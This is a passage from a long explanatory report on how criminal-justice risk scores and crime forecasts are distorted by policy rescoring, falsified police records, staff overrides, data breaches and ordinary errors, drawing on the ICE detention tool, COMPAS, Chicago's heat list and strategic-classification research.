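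Suspected gang affiliation at first added 7 points to the public safety score, then 5, then 9. From February 2015, suspicion alone was enough for a high score and a recommendation to detain without bond. Identification by an untested informant counted as affiliation. In one training example, officers were told to score a man as affiliated even though he had distanced himself from the gang since his teens.

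Some changes made release more likely. In January 2014, DHS lowered the severity ratings of petty larceny and illegal re-entry, and gave more weight to family ties. In February 2015, most traffic offences stopped counting towards the public safety score. Previously, two in five years had been enough for a medium risk rating.

The February 2015 version also changed what "flight risk" measured. The Obama administration had made recent arrivals a priority for enforcement, and the tool now added 14 points for anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014. It dropped most of the earlier signs of flight, including a history of absconding.

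Suppose a woman with no criminal record crossed the border in March 2014. By the following January, she has lived for more than six months at the same address with her immediate family, including a child who is a US citizen. Under the rules then in force, each of those three ties subtracts 3 points, for a total of −9. The tool rates her a low flight risk and recommends release. A month later she is no more likely to abscond, but the February rules subtract only 1 point for each tie and add 14 for her date of entry. Her total is now 11, so the tool rates her a high flight risk and leaves the decision to a supervisor.

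### Why the rules changed

In February 2013, supervisors overrode a quarter of the tool's recommendations. The most common reason was that the person was in a fast-track form of deportation, where the tool recommended bond but supervisors refused it. The next most common was drink-driving, because some field offices never offered bond to anyone with a drink-driving record, whatever the tool recommended.

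DHS responded by changing the tool. It told field offices in a 2014 memo that the new scores would match the agency's priorities and supervisors' decisions more closely and reduce overrides. Evans and Koulish found no evidence that DHS had checked whether people rated low risk committed crimes after release. Fitting the scores to supervisors' decisions would reduce overrides even if those decisions had nothing to do with risk.

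The change also removed part of the record of supervisors' disagreement with the tool. Supervisors had to write down a reason when they overrode a recommendation. When the output was "supervisor to determine", there was no recommendation to override, so they didn't have to give a reason. Many people with minor records moved from "release" into this category.

The tool's designers seem to have known that some scores exaggerated danger. A charge of drink-driving or domestic violence added 7 points, as many as intentional homicide. But to set the security level for people already in detention, the tool used the ordinary severity of these offences, which was low or moderate, instead of the 7 points.

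The tool had rarely recommended release from the start. Within a month of the national rollout, it was recommending release for 0.8% of people, although supervisors released 10%. In 2017, DHS removed the release output, according to a Reuters investigation that Evans and Koulish cite. The detention rate for people with no criminal history then tripled. The software change probably doesn't account for the whole increase, because the Trump administration changed its enforcement policies in the same period.

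The officials who changed the scores had authority over the rules, so this was not a security breach, and passwords and access controls would not have prevented it. Evans and Koulish call the changes manipulation and argue that they made the detentions unconstitutional, since civil detention of migrants must be based on danger or flight risk. That is a legal argument, but the documents do establish that DHS deliberately changed the scores to fit staff practice and enforcement policy.

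### The lawsuit in New York

The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued over the tool's use in ICE's New York field office. According to their analysis of government data, reported by The Intercept, the tool recommended detention without bond for 53% of people it rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and for 97% between June 2017 and September 2019.

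The plaintiffs' figures for one office imply that the share of low-risk people who avoided such a recommendation fell from 47% to 3%. Some of the 47% may have received a bond recommendation or a referral to a supervisor, so this share isn't quite a release rate.

The plaintiffs also found that the New York office had departed from the tool's recommendation less than 1% of the time since 2017. Staff may have deferred to the tool, or the agency may have already changed it to produce the answer staff wanted. Immigration judges later granted bond to about 40% of the people the office detained, according to the lawsuit, but some had waited weeks or months for a hearing.

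An ICE spokesperson told The Intercept that she was not familiar with the lawsuit or inclined to comment on pending litigation. In 2020, a federal judge in New York granted the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction, an order made before the final ruling.

### Falsified police records

Proof that someone falsified police records is easier to find than proof that the records changed a forecast. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified thirteen jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing around the time of official findings of corrupt, biased or otherwise illegal police work. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to a predictive system.

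Those nine cannot all be counted as cases of tampering, because "available" does not mean that the system used the data, and the study's term "dirty data" covers racially biased arrests as well as invented ones. The study gives Chicago as an example of a city feeding such data directly into its predictive system. In New Orleans, it found an extremely high risk that this had happened or could happen. Maricopa County, Arizona, had disclosed too little about its systems for a proper assessment.

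New York provides some of the clearest evidence of deliberate falsification. In a survey, more than a hundred retired police captains and more senior officers said the pressure to reduce crime every year had led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Other accounts described commanders who went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. An independent audit that the police department commissioned later confirmed that the statistics had been manipulated.

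Some officers also invented crimes. A former narcotics detective testified that his squad had fabricated drug charges against innocent people to meet arrest quotas. The department's records could therefore contain too few serious crimes and too many minor arrests.

In 2015, New York's police signed a contract with the technology company Azavea for a system to forecast crime from historical records. As of 2019, neither the police nor Azavea had explained how they would deal with manipulated data, according to Richardson and colleagues. False records could plausibly have reached the forecasts, but that doesn't establish that they changed where any patrol went. Baltimore had its own scandals over planted evidence and falsified reports, but as of June 2018 its police had only expressed interest in buying a predictive system.

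Downgrading crimes would affect a forecast most if some districts did it more than others. Suppose a simple system sends a patrol to whichever of two districts recorded more robberies last month. The first had 30 and the second 28. If both record one robbery in ten as a lesser offence, the counts fall to about 27 and 25, and the patrol still goes to the first district. If only the first does so, its count falls below the second's 28 and it loses the patrol. A commander who downgraded crimes to get better figures could lose officers the district needed, without having thought about the forecast.

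In 2020, prosecutors charged several Los Angeles police officers with falsifying cards from street interviews so that people appeared to be gang members. California's attorney general then withdrew other agencies' access to the Los Angeles department's entries in CalGang, the state's gang database. CalGang does not make forecasts, but until 2019 the department also ran Operation LASER, a programme that scored individuals and added points for gang membership. A false gang label could have raised someone's LASER score, although the charges were only accusations and did not depend on showing that this had happened.

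### The dispute over crime figures in Washington, DC

In August 2025, President Trump took temporary control of Washington's police, saying violent crime was getting worse. City officials said it was already falling. Whether the police had been recording crime honestly became a national political question, and several inquiries followed.

The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee accused Pamela Smith, then the chief of police, of manipulating the figures. *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report* summarises its case, which relies on testimony from police commanders. The commanders described a culture of fear, and the committee concluded that Smith had punished and removed officers for reporting accurate numbers. The committee's Democratic staff published a report disputing the claims the administration had used to justify its intervention. Smith denied telling any officer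 to change the numbers, according to the Washington Examiner's *DC inspector general opens investigation into police's crime reporting system*. She left office at the end of 2025.

The US attorney's office in Washington investigated separately and found that police had misclassified a significant number of reports, making crime appear lower than it was. Neither that investigation nor the committee's found grounds for criminal charges (Fields, 2026, *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*). In May 2026, the police department announced it had put 13 officers on leave during an internal investigation. Two had left the department by late July.

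The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) examines how easily false data could enter the system. It covers records from 2015 to 2025. Inspectors interviewed 30 officers and staff, rode along with patrols and reviewed a sample of incident reports. They did not test whether the published statistics were accurate, as NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* also points out. According to Fields, the inspectors' report did not indicate fraud or intent.

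It did describe a system in which tampering would have been hard to notice. Until about 2013, a unit outside the patrol chain of command compared each crime's classification with the officer's written account and could send the report back. The department closed the unit and did not replace it. The records software lacked basic controls over who could view and change data. Several staff said someone could reclassify a report after submission without the original officer knowing. The department also did not systematically track how often supervisors rejected reports or corrected classifications, so it could not tell whether one district was making far more corrections than another.

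In August 2025, a police supervisor told a dispatcher to log three calls under one case number, believing they were about the same event. The dispatcher asked for clarification, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries close together. This was an honest mistake, and staff said such cases were uncommon. If nobody had asked, the records would have shown one burglary instead of three, in the kind of cluster that forecasting software is meant to detect.

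The inspector general's report also explains why two official counts can disagree without any manipulation. For 2025, the police department's public system showed 126 homicides in the city and the FBI's showed 116, and both were correct under their own rules. An assault with pepper spray may count as a simple assault in the department's system and an aggravated assault in the FBI's. An outsider could easily mistake such a gap for evidence of tampering.

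In Washington, inspectors have documented weak controls, and federal prosecutors have reported widespread misclassification. The claim that the former chief directed it remains an allegation. The inspector general says the department uses crime data to deploy patrols, so a commander could move officers after reading a misclassified crime in a daily report, without any predictive software. The findings do not establish that any such software used the disputed records.

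### Staff who ignore or override a tool

Staff can also change what happens to someone by disregarding the tool's output. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania's criminal courts and related agencies, including 15 judges, about a sentencing tool the state introduced in July 2020. The tool adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, to a maximum of 18. Being under 21, for example, adds 5 points.

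Judges do not see the total score. If someone scores low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form, as a suggestion that the judge order a background report. These reports were meant to help judges find people suited to alternative sentences.

Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. Five called it useless or worthless. Some did not know where on the form to look, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe the county had such a tool. The state sentencing commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, but she thinks they were probably more interested in risk tools than most, so actual use may be even lower.

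None of this is tampering. The tool is advisory, and judges had practical reasons to ignore it. A background report can take 60 days or more, and a defendant facing a minor sentence might spend that time in jail. But whether officials use a tool affects what an attacker could gain by changing its output. Changing a defendant's score in Pennsylvania would at most add or remove two words that most of these judges never looked at. The same change in ICE's New York office, where staff almost always followed the recommendation, could have decided whether a person was detained.

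Following a tool only some of the time can do more harm than ignoring it. Pruss cites research from Kentucky, where judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and racial disparities in pretrial release grew. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. Yet by departing from the tool, judges there also spared young people some of the longer sentences it would have produced. These patterns across many cases cannot prove what any one judge intended.

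Staff may also fail to complete a tool. Soon after the immigration tool's national launch, officers were completing it for 83% of the people they took into custody, but the rate was much lower in the areas run from San Antonio, Dallas and El Paso. Evans and Koulish suggest an innocent reason, that officers initially had to complete it even for fast-track deportations. Whatever the reason, if staff complete a tool only for some people, its data can mislead anyone who later uses it to check the scores.

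Some resistance involves spoiling data. Pruss describes fieldwork by two sociologists: Sarah Brayne studied Los Angeles police officers who used PredPol, and Angèle Christin studied prosecutors and judges who used a pretrial tool. Both groups worried that managers would use the technology to monitor them and limit their discretion. Their resistance included dragging their feet and "data obfuscation", which means manipulating a system's data to make it useless. Depending on which data they spoil, staff could poison a forecast or only hide their own movements from a supervisor. They did this to protect their independence, so an agency that looked only for people seeking a particular score or patrol would miss it.

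### Break-ins and exposed data

Outsiders have repeatedly gained access to police and court data, though access alone does not change a score. In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo published an analysis of millions of PredPol forecasts found on an unsecured server. Anyone who found the files could see where the software had told police to go. That could help someone filing false crime reports check whether the reports had changed the forecasts. Altering the forecasts directly would have required more than the ability to read the files.

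In August 2025, the administrative office of the US federal courts acknowledged sophisticated and persistent cyberattacks on its case management system, which holds court filings. The main concern in public accounts was that intruders had reached sealed documents, some of which could identify confidential informants. Two years earlier, the security researcher Jason Parker disclosed that flaws in court-record software used in several states exposed sealed and confidential files. Those flaws made intrusion possible, but they are weaker evidence than a record of an actual intrusion.

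An intruder who copies a defendant's file may endanger the defendant and any witnesses, but doesn't change the risk score. If the intruder instead deletes a recent missed hearing, the PSA will rate the defendant as less likely to miss court even though the model is working correctly, and the judge will see nothing unusual.

Alteration can also be harder to discover than theft. Thieves sometimes expose a theft by selling or publishing the documents, but an intruder who deletes an entry benefits only if nobody notices. An agency could find the deletion by comparing the current database with a backup made before the change, if it has one and someone has a reason to look.

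### Has an outsider attacked a deployed model?

None of these cases involved an outsider using adversarial machine learning against a working risk score or crime forecast. The laboratory attacks did not involve a tool in use. The closest real attempts were the hidden instructions in court filings in Connecticut and Brazil, which were aimed at AI systems that read documents.

Such attacks may be rare because simpler methods work better. Insiders can change a record or override a result without technical skill, and few defendants could poison a model in time for their hearing. People with the technical skills can usually make more money from fraud or ransom than from changing a stranger's risk score.

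The other explanation is that attacks happen and nobody detects them. The way the documented cases came to light gives this some support. The immigration rules emerged after years of litigation, when a court settlement forced an agency to hand over documents. Retired officers and a whistleblower revealed New York's manipulated statistics, and commanders made the accusations in Washington in testimony. An attack by an outsider working alone would be harder to discover in these ways, because the outsider has no colleagues to report it and no duty to keep records of it.

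The lack of a confirmed case is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if each attack is likely to be discovered. Suppose each attack had a 3% chance of discovery. The probability that none would be discovered is 54% for 20 attacks (0.97^20) and 0.2% for 200. The lack of a confirmed case would then be good evidence against hundreds of attacks but almost none against a couple of dozen. If existing checks could not detect a certain kind of attack at all, the lack of a confirmed case would be no evidence of how common it was.

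Technically sophisticated attacks still seem more likely to be rare than common but undetected, because they achieve little that simpler methods can't. Rarity is a less convincing explanation for plain false entries, which take no special skill and which systems like Washington's were poorly equipped to catch. An agency could estimate its detection rate by planting 100 false entries in a test copy of its records and counting how many its ordinary checks find. If the checks found only three, the lack of past discoveries would be weak evidence that false entries are rare.

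## What happens when a score or forecast is wrong?

Risk scores that are too high mostly hurt defendants and their families, while scores that are too low hurt the people those defendants go on to harm. An adversary who changes a tool's error rates therefore also changes who gets hurt.

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 would reoffend if released. It flags 60% of those 200 as high risk, and 25% of the other 800. The top row of this table shows the result, and the other rows show how an adversary could change it. All the numbers are invented.

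| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | Correctly rated low | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 120 | 200 | 80 | 600 | 72% |
| Tool flags 50% of reoffenders instead of 60% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 600 | 70% |
| Tool flags 30% of the others instead of 25% | 120 | 240 | 80 | 560 | 68% |
| Higher cut-off: tool flags 50% of reoffenders and 18% of the others | 100 | 144 | 100 | 656 | 76% |

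Even without interference, most of the people the tool flags would not have reoffended. Raising the false positive rate by 5 percentage points adds 40 false alarms, because that rate applies to the 800 people who would not reoffend, while lowering the detection rate by 10 points adds only 20 missed cases among the 200 who would.

The counts don't measure harm. A false alarm might put someone in jail for a week and lose them their job, and a missed reoffender might go on to shoplift or to murder someone. Accuracy is also a poor guide to harm. The higher cut-off misses 20 more reoffenders than the original tool but is more accurate, and a tool that flagged nobody would be 80% accurate. A defendant who altered only his own score would change these totals by one.

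### One wrong answer in San Francisco

In 2017, a mistake in a PSA gave a San Francisco judge too low a score for a man who took part in a murder five days later. The organisation that completed the assessment called the mistake a staff error, and no published account suggests tampering.

Police arrested 19-year-old Lamonte Mims on 4 July for gun possession and parole violations, according to *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?*, an NPR report republished by KPBS. He was already on felony probation and had spent three months in jail. On 11 July, Judge Sharon Reardon followed the risk assessment's recommendation and released him on condition that he check in regularly. On 16 July, Mims and Fantasy Decuir robbed Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer, at the Twin Peaks viewpoint, and Decuir shot him dead.

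Reports differ on how the mistake happened. ABC7 News reported that the ninth question asked whether Mims had served time on an earlier sentence, and that Mims wrongly answered "no". But Nancy Rubin, who ran the nonprofit responsible for the assessments, told NPR that her staff had miscalculated the days he had spent in jail. Her account fits the PSA better, because staff normally take the answers from records. She also promised to retrain staff in reading jail sentences on rap sheets, the official records of arrests and convictions. Both reports may describe the same error, if staff counted too few days and marked "no" as a result. There may have been other errors, since the Bay Area Reporter cites a television report that the calculation had also left out "other factors".

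French's sister told ABC7 News that Rubin had written to the judges that a correct assessment would not have recommended release. French's partner, Brian Higginbotham, called the mistake "a one point error on a math test". The sister also complained that nobody had opposed the release, while a spokesman for the district attorney said prosecutors disagreed with how the assessment was calculated. These accounts could both be true, since prosecutors can dispute a score without asking the judge to keep someone in jail.

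The judge still made the decision, and she had the rap sheet and the charges as well as the score. She might have released Mims even with a correct assessment. No one can know whether Decuir would have gone out to rob someone without Mims. A jury convicted both of first-degree murder, and in December 2024 a judge sentenced them to life without parole, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life* (2024).

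The case shows that one or a few wrong answers can reverse a PSA recommendation. An employee who deliberately entered the same "no" would have got the same result without knowing any of the weights.

### How would anyone know how common such errors are?

After the murder, a spokesman for the district attorney told NPR that staff had miscalculated assessments "on many occasions". Nine years later, the city's institutions were still arguing about how to check the assessments. The sheriff's office reviewed a sample of 22 and found them 98% accurate, above its goal of 85%. The San Francisco Superior Court objected in its *Response to San Francisco Pretrials' (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) that the same nonprofit had completed 8,134 assessments in 2025, so the sample was 0.27% of a year's work. The court put the margin of error at 20 to 21 percentage points.

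That margin applies to a result near 50% and is too wide for one near 98%, but the court was right that a sample of 22 was too small. Even if all 22 had been free of errors, up to about one in eight of all assessments, or roughly 1,000 a year, could still contain one.

The meaning of the 98% figure is also unclear. The reviewers may have counted individual answers rather than whole assessments, since one faulty assessment out of 22 would give 95% and none would give 100%. Each assessment has nine factors, so there would be 198 answers, and four wrong ones would give 98%. If those four were in different assessments, 18% of the assessments would contain an error, and one wrong answer may have been enough in the Mims case.

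The court had its own interest in the argument because it wanted to move the work to the city's probation department. A larger random sample would answer the question regardless of who was right about the contract. The court says the usual target is 300 to 400 cases.

### A parole score with a wrong box ticked

The error went in the opposite direction for Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) reports that a prison employee filling in his COMPAS assessment ticked "yes" on a question where the answer should have been "no". The parole board turned him down in 2016 but released him in 2017, when he still had the same faulty score.

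The wrongly ticked answer is well documented, but its effect is less certain. An article in Washington Monthly by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reports that Rodríguez showed the error was significant. Her New York Times article, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), says he could not explain its effect or persuade anyone to correct it, because the company keeps the weights secret. He may have had good evidence that the answer mattered but no official calculation to prove it.

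The Times gives the high score as the reason the board denied him parole in 2016. Since the board released him a year later with the score unchanged, the score alone did not decide the outcome. The error may have kept him in prison for up to an extra year, but neither article can establish what the board would have done in 2016 if the answer had been correct.

*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) cites other people besides Rodríguez who received wrong COMPAS scores because of mistakes in their criminal histories and could not correct them after the decision. An adversary who wanted to keep someone in prison could exploit the same weakness by falsely ticking one box, and the prisoner might find the error as hard to undo as Rodríguez did.

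### Chicago's "heat list"

In mid-2013, police officers and a social worker visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old in Chicago with arrests for marijuana offences and street gambling but no record of violence. According to The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021), they told him an algorithm rated him more likely than 99.9% of the city's population to be shot or connected to a shooting. They offered him help finding work and warned him that police would be watching.

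The list's first version counted the homicide victims a person was linked to through shared arrests, directly or through one other person. It did not distinguish likely shooters from likely victims. The commander who visited McDaniel knew that McDaniel's best friend had been killed and told him the same could happen to him, according to Knight Science Journalism.

McDaniel says officers then began to follow him and question his managers at work. They searched a safe at the shop where he worked, found a small amount of marijuana and charged him with possession. Neighbours noticed the police attention and suspected he was an informer. He says that is why people shot him on two occasions, the second in August 2020.

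A surveillance video shows the 2020 attack. The Verge could not confirm the earlier shooting from police records, which the department releases only to people who know the exact date. The claim that the list led to both shootings rests on McDaniel's own account. If he is right, the forecast helped cause the event it predicted, but it would still appear as correct in a table of outcomes.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the 426 people on the first list with unlisted people who had similar records and scores over a year. Listed people were 39% more likely to have some recorded contact with the police. The data showed no difference in how likely they were to be shot or killed.

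People on the police department's list of likely victims were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on only nine arrests, and extra police contact did not seem to explain it. The department told the researchers that officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. Someone wrongly listed as a likely victim could therefore come under suspicion for a crime.

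This average is weak evidence about McDaniel's experience. Only one of the city's 22 police districts made formal visits of the kind he received, and those visits reached fewer than 5% of the people listed. Any harm they caused might not show up in an average over all 426 people.

Most of the list's predictions did not come true within the year. Of the 426 people on it, 29 were shot, killed or arrested for a shooting, and three of them were homicide victims. In the same period 405 people were killed in Chicago, so more than 99% of the homicide victims were not on the list. The developers later reported much better results from a revised model. They said that 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

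The later versions scored far more people. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, including everyone arrested in the four years before the last calculation. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the scores had not changed for almost two and a half years. The scores counted arrests even when the person had been acquitted. Some records had no age at last arrest, although age strongly affected the score, and others showed criminal activity after the person's death.

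Errors could also spread beyond the police. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read. The department sometimes sent scores to prosecutors, and under its own rules, people it had warned could face harsher charges if arrested again. One district commander believed about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, although the department's data identified 16.3% as confirmed members. Correcting a false entry in the original database would not have corrected the arrest reports or what officers believed. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

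### How often are scores wrong anyway?

An attack is harder to detect in a tool that already makes many mistakes. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores for 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over two years. It counted medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending and found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. COMPAS flagged 32% of the people who did not reoffend and missed 37% of those who did.

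Of the people COMPAS flagged, 61% reoffended. That figure is probably too high, because ProPublica's file contained too many reoffenders. With Barenstein's corrected reoffending rate of 36.2% and the same error rates, the share would be about 52%.

In 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether untrained people could predict reoffending as well as COMPAS. They recruited 400 people online and gave them short descriptions of real defendants from the same county, listing each defendant's age, sex, current charge and earlier offences. The participants averaged 62% accuracy, about the same as the 65% for COMPAS.

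In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got almost the same result, but then showed that the result depended on the experiment's conditions. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether it was right, feedback that judges rarely get. Almost half of the defendants had also been rearrested, so participants didn't need to judge how rare reoffending was.

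When participants predicted rearrest for a violent crime, which happened in 11% of cases, they were right 60% of the time without feedback and 83% with it. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, which is no better than predicting that nobody would be rearrested.

Rankings give a better comparison. In one set of cases from another widely used tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, only 9% of people returned to prison. The half that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, barely better than chance, while the tool's riskiest half contained 74%. So a risk tool can add useful information and still be wrong about many individuals.

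### Why the errors fall unequally

ProPublica found that COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. It rated 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white reoffenders as lower risk. Northpointe rejected the accusation of bias. Defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at similar rates in both groups, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

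Both sets of figures can be right, because the recorded reoffending rates differed. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second would reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who would reoffend, and 60% of its flags are correct. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200, which is 40% of the 500 who would not reoffend. In the second, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120, which is 17% of the 700 who would not reoffend. Unless the tool is perfect or the reoffending rates are equal, these three percentages cannot all be the same for both groups.

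Part of the dispute is about what counts as fair, which no calculation can settle. Rudin and colleagues also challenge ProPublica's claim that race predicted higher scores after adjusting for age and criminal history. They say its analysis assumed a linear relationship between age and scores, which apparently did not hold in Broward County, but ProPublica's published model sorted people into three age bands. The gap in error rates does not depend on that model, because it comes from simple counts. But Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age would have a similar gap.

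Reoffending rates depend on whom police arrest, so a score can look equally accurate for two groups and still treat one worse.

A known racial gap in error rates can hide an attack. If someone tampered with the tool and the false positive rate for Black defendants rose from 45% to 48%, a reviewer could easily attribute the increase to the existing gap.

### Why manipulation may go unnoticed

A person in jail cannot prove that he would have stayed out of trouble if released. Suppose judges in the opening example detain everyone the tool flags. The court then learns outcomes only for the 680 people it releases, of whom 80 (11.8%) reoffend. If an adversary adds 40 false alarms, the court releases 640 people and 80 still reoffend. The rate rises to 12.5%, but the court cannot tell from the rate that it has jailed 40 more people who would not have reoffended. An official might take the rise as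 a reason to be stricter.

Missed cases leave more evidence, because the people missed are free to reoffend. If the adversary instead makes the tool miss 20 more reoffenders, the reoffending rate among those released rises to 14.3%. That is about the largest rise chance would normally produce in a group this size, so the court would need more cases to be confident that something had changed. A single altered score would be undetectable from the rate.

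Judges release some people whom a tool flags as high risk, and those people's outcomes are a partial check on the tool's accuracy. But judges presumably choose the people who seem safest, so the tool would seem to overestimate risk more than it does. Releasing flagged people at random would be a fairer test, though few judges would agree to it.

Patrols make it similarly hard to tell whether a crime forecast was wrong. If officers go to a marked block and record an offence, the forecast looks correct, and feedback loops can strengthen that impression. If they find nothing, the police can say that their presence prevented the crime. Lum and Isaac concluded in *To predict and serve?* that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime". An error would be just as hard to detect if someone had used false reports to move the forecast to a different block.

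Ordinary mistakes in the data also make an attack harder to detect. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and its check of 400 random cases found errors in 3.75% of them. In laboratory tests on the same county's data, an adversary needed to change only 1% of the labels to reverse some predictions. Accidental mismatches do less damage because nobody has chosen them to affect a particular person, but an auditor would expect to find a few false labels even without an attack.

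Rudin and colleagues found many Broward County defendants with long criminal histories and surprisingly low COMPAS scores. They could not tell whether the scores were wrong or, if they were, whether the cause was typing mistakes, faulty calculations or something else.

Even an honest evaluation can hide a change, because the result depends on how the evaluator defines failure. According to the San Francisco sheriff's figures, 94% of people under pretrial supervision in 2025 were not arraigned on a new charge or a violation of probation or parole. The court counted any new arrest as a failure and got a success rate of 69.5%. Its figure covers cases instead of people and assumes that supervision lasted until each case ended, so neither number is a simple correction of the other. An agency could make its tool look safer by switching from arrests to arraignments, without altering any records.

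### Do judges follow the scores?

A wrong score does harm only if someone acts on it. If an adversary causes 40 extra false alarms and judges respond by detaining half of the people flagged, about 20 more people go to jail.

How much people rely on these tools varies widely. Most of the Pennsylvania judges Pruss interviewed did not regularly use their sentencing tool, while immigration staff in New York almost always followed theirs. In San Francisco, Reardon followed the recommendation for Mims even though she had the rap sheet in front of her. Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor, told NPR that judges find it hard to go against a tool that is "couched in science" because they don't want to look capricious. His county did not use the PSA, so he was giving an opinion about judges elsewhere.

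Parole boards may follow high scores more readily than low ones. In *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, Heller, Green and colleagues (2021) reviewed parole hearings in New York State, where the board had refused Rodríguez, and found that commissioners sometimes denied parole despite low COMPAS scores. In 90% of the sampled interviews, the board based its refusal at least partly on the original crime, which no prisoner can change. San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* reports that the review covered 168 transcripts and that most of the people refused had low scores. A prisoner who lowered his score might therefore gain very little. The review does not show how much a low score helped the people the board released.

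An official who is free to disagree with a score or forecast can limit the damage only if something else in the file reveals the error. A judge who sees a rap sheet listing three months in jail next to a form marked "no" for past jail time may notice the conflict. If someone has deleted the jail sentence from the rap sheet, the two documents match, and the judge can't find the error by comparing them.

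Louisiana has removed this safeguard for many prisoners. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a "moderate risk"* (2025) reports that under state law, a risk score alone can bar someone from parole. The man in the title, Calvin Alexander, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had a clean disciplinary record, had taken anger management classes and was preparing for a parole hearing when the score made him ineligible. The article does not say that anyone tampered with his score. But if a clerk had entered a false answer, the parole board could not have disregarded the resulting score.

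## Does secrecy protect these systems, and can an audit be deceived?

Secrecy protects only the parts of a risk tool that people could exploit if they understood them, and in most tools those parts are small. A defendant can't remove a past conviction by learning how many points it adds. Secrecy does more for a patrol forecast, because a burglar who saw it could use it to avoid the police that night. But secrecy also prevents people from contesting what they can't see. Outside auditors can reduce this problem, though laboratory experiments show that a model's owner can deceive some common auditing software.

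### When knowing the rule helps people beat it

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with an example from school admissions. Children tend to do better at school if their parents own many books, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. But once parents know the school is counting books, they can fill an attic with unread ones, and the number stops being useful.

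The paper treats this as a game in two steps. First, a player called the Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Then the other player, the Contestant, sees the rule and decides whether to change his features. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so getting from one to the other is worth 2. A rejected Contestant with features x therefore changes them to y if:

f(y) = 1 and c(x, y) < 2

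Here f is the Jury's rule, where 1 means acceptance, and c is the cost of the change. The Jury wants to judge people correctly by their original features, so it needs a rule that still works after they change those features in response.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a numerical example that fits a court fairly well. Suppose a court offers treatment instead of jail and scores people from 1 to 100 on how well the programme suits them. Everyone whose true score is 50 or more should get a place. People can raise their scores by exaggerating in the interview, but each extra point cancels out a third of the benefit of getting a place, so exaggerating is worthwhile only up to two points.

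If the court announces a cut-off of 50, people with true scores of 48 and 49 will exaggerate and get in. If it announces 52, people at 50 and 51 will exaggerate to reach 52, people at 49 won't bother, and the programme will take exactly the right people. But someone at 50 who answers honestly will lose his place.

A rule that assumes people are perfectly rational can wrongly reject those who don't manipulate their features, perhaps because they fear a loss more than they value an equal gain. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) call this mistake over-defence in *Beyond Rational Illusion*. Research on offenders suggests that many answer questionnaires fairly honestly, so a court that raised its cut-off to allow for lying could make this mistake often.

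Secrecy could avoid the problem. If nobody knows which answers count, the court can leave the cut-off at 50 and honest people keep their places. This argument is strongest for answers that are easy to change and hard to check, such as those about friends and attitudes.

Defendants can still guess that criminal friends count against them. Hardt and colleagues note that information about a secret rule may leak, and that outsiders can often learn the rule from its results. They don't consider secrecy a robust solution, although they accept that some classifiers may need it to perform well.

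Secrecy can also make a rule less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming, and give a condition under which it is above zero. In the example, if the court sets the cut-off at 52 but keeps it secret, people at 50 and 51 may not realise they need to reach 52, and the court will reject them by mistake.

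A court could instead remove the incentive to exaggerate by assigning some places at random. If it gave places to a third of people scoring 49, two-thirds of those scoring 50 and everyone scoring 51 or above, the benefit of each extra point would exactly offset the effort of faking it, so nobody would gain by exaggerating. But two people with the same score could get different results, and Braverman and Garg acknowledge that the law may forbid this. The court would also be tempted to return to a fixed cut-off of 50 once everyone was answering honestly.

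### Gaming and real improvement

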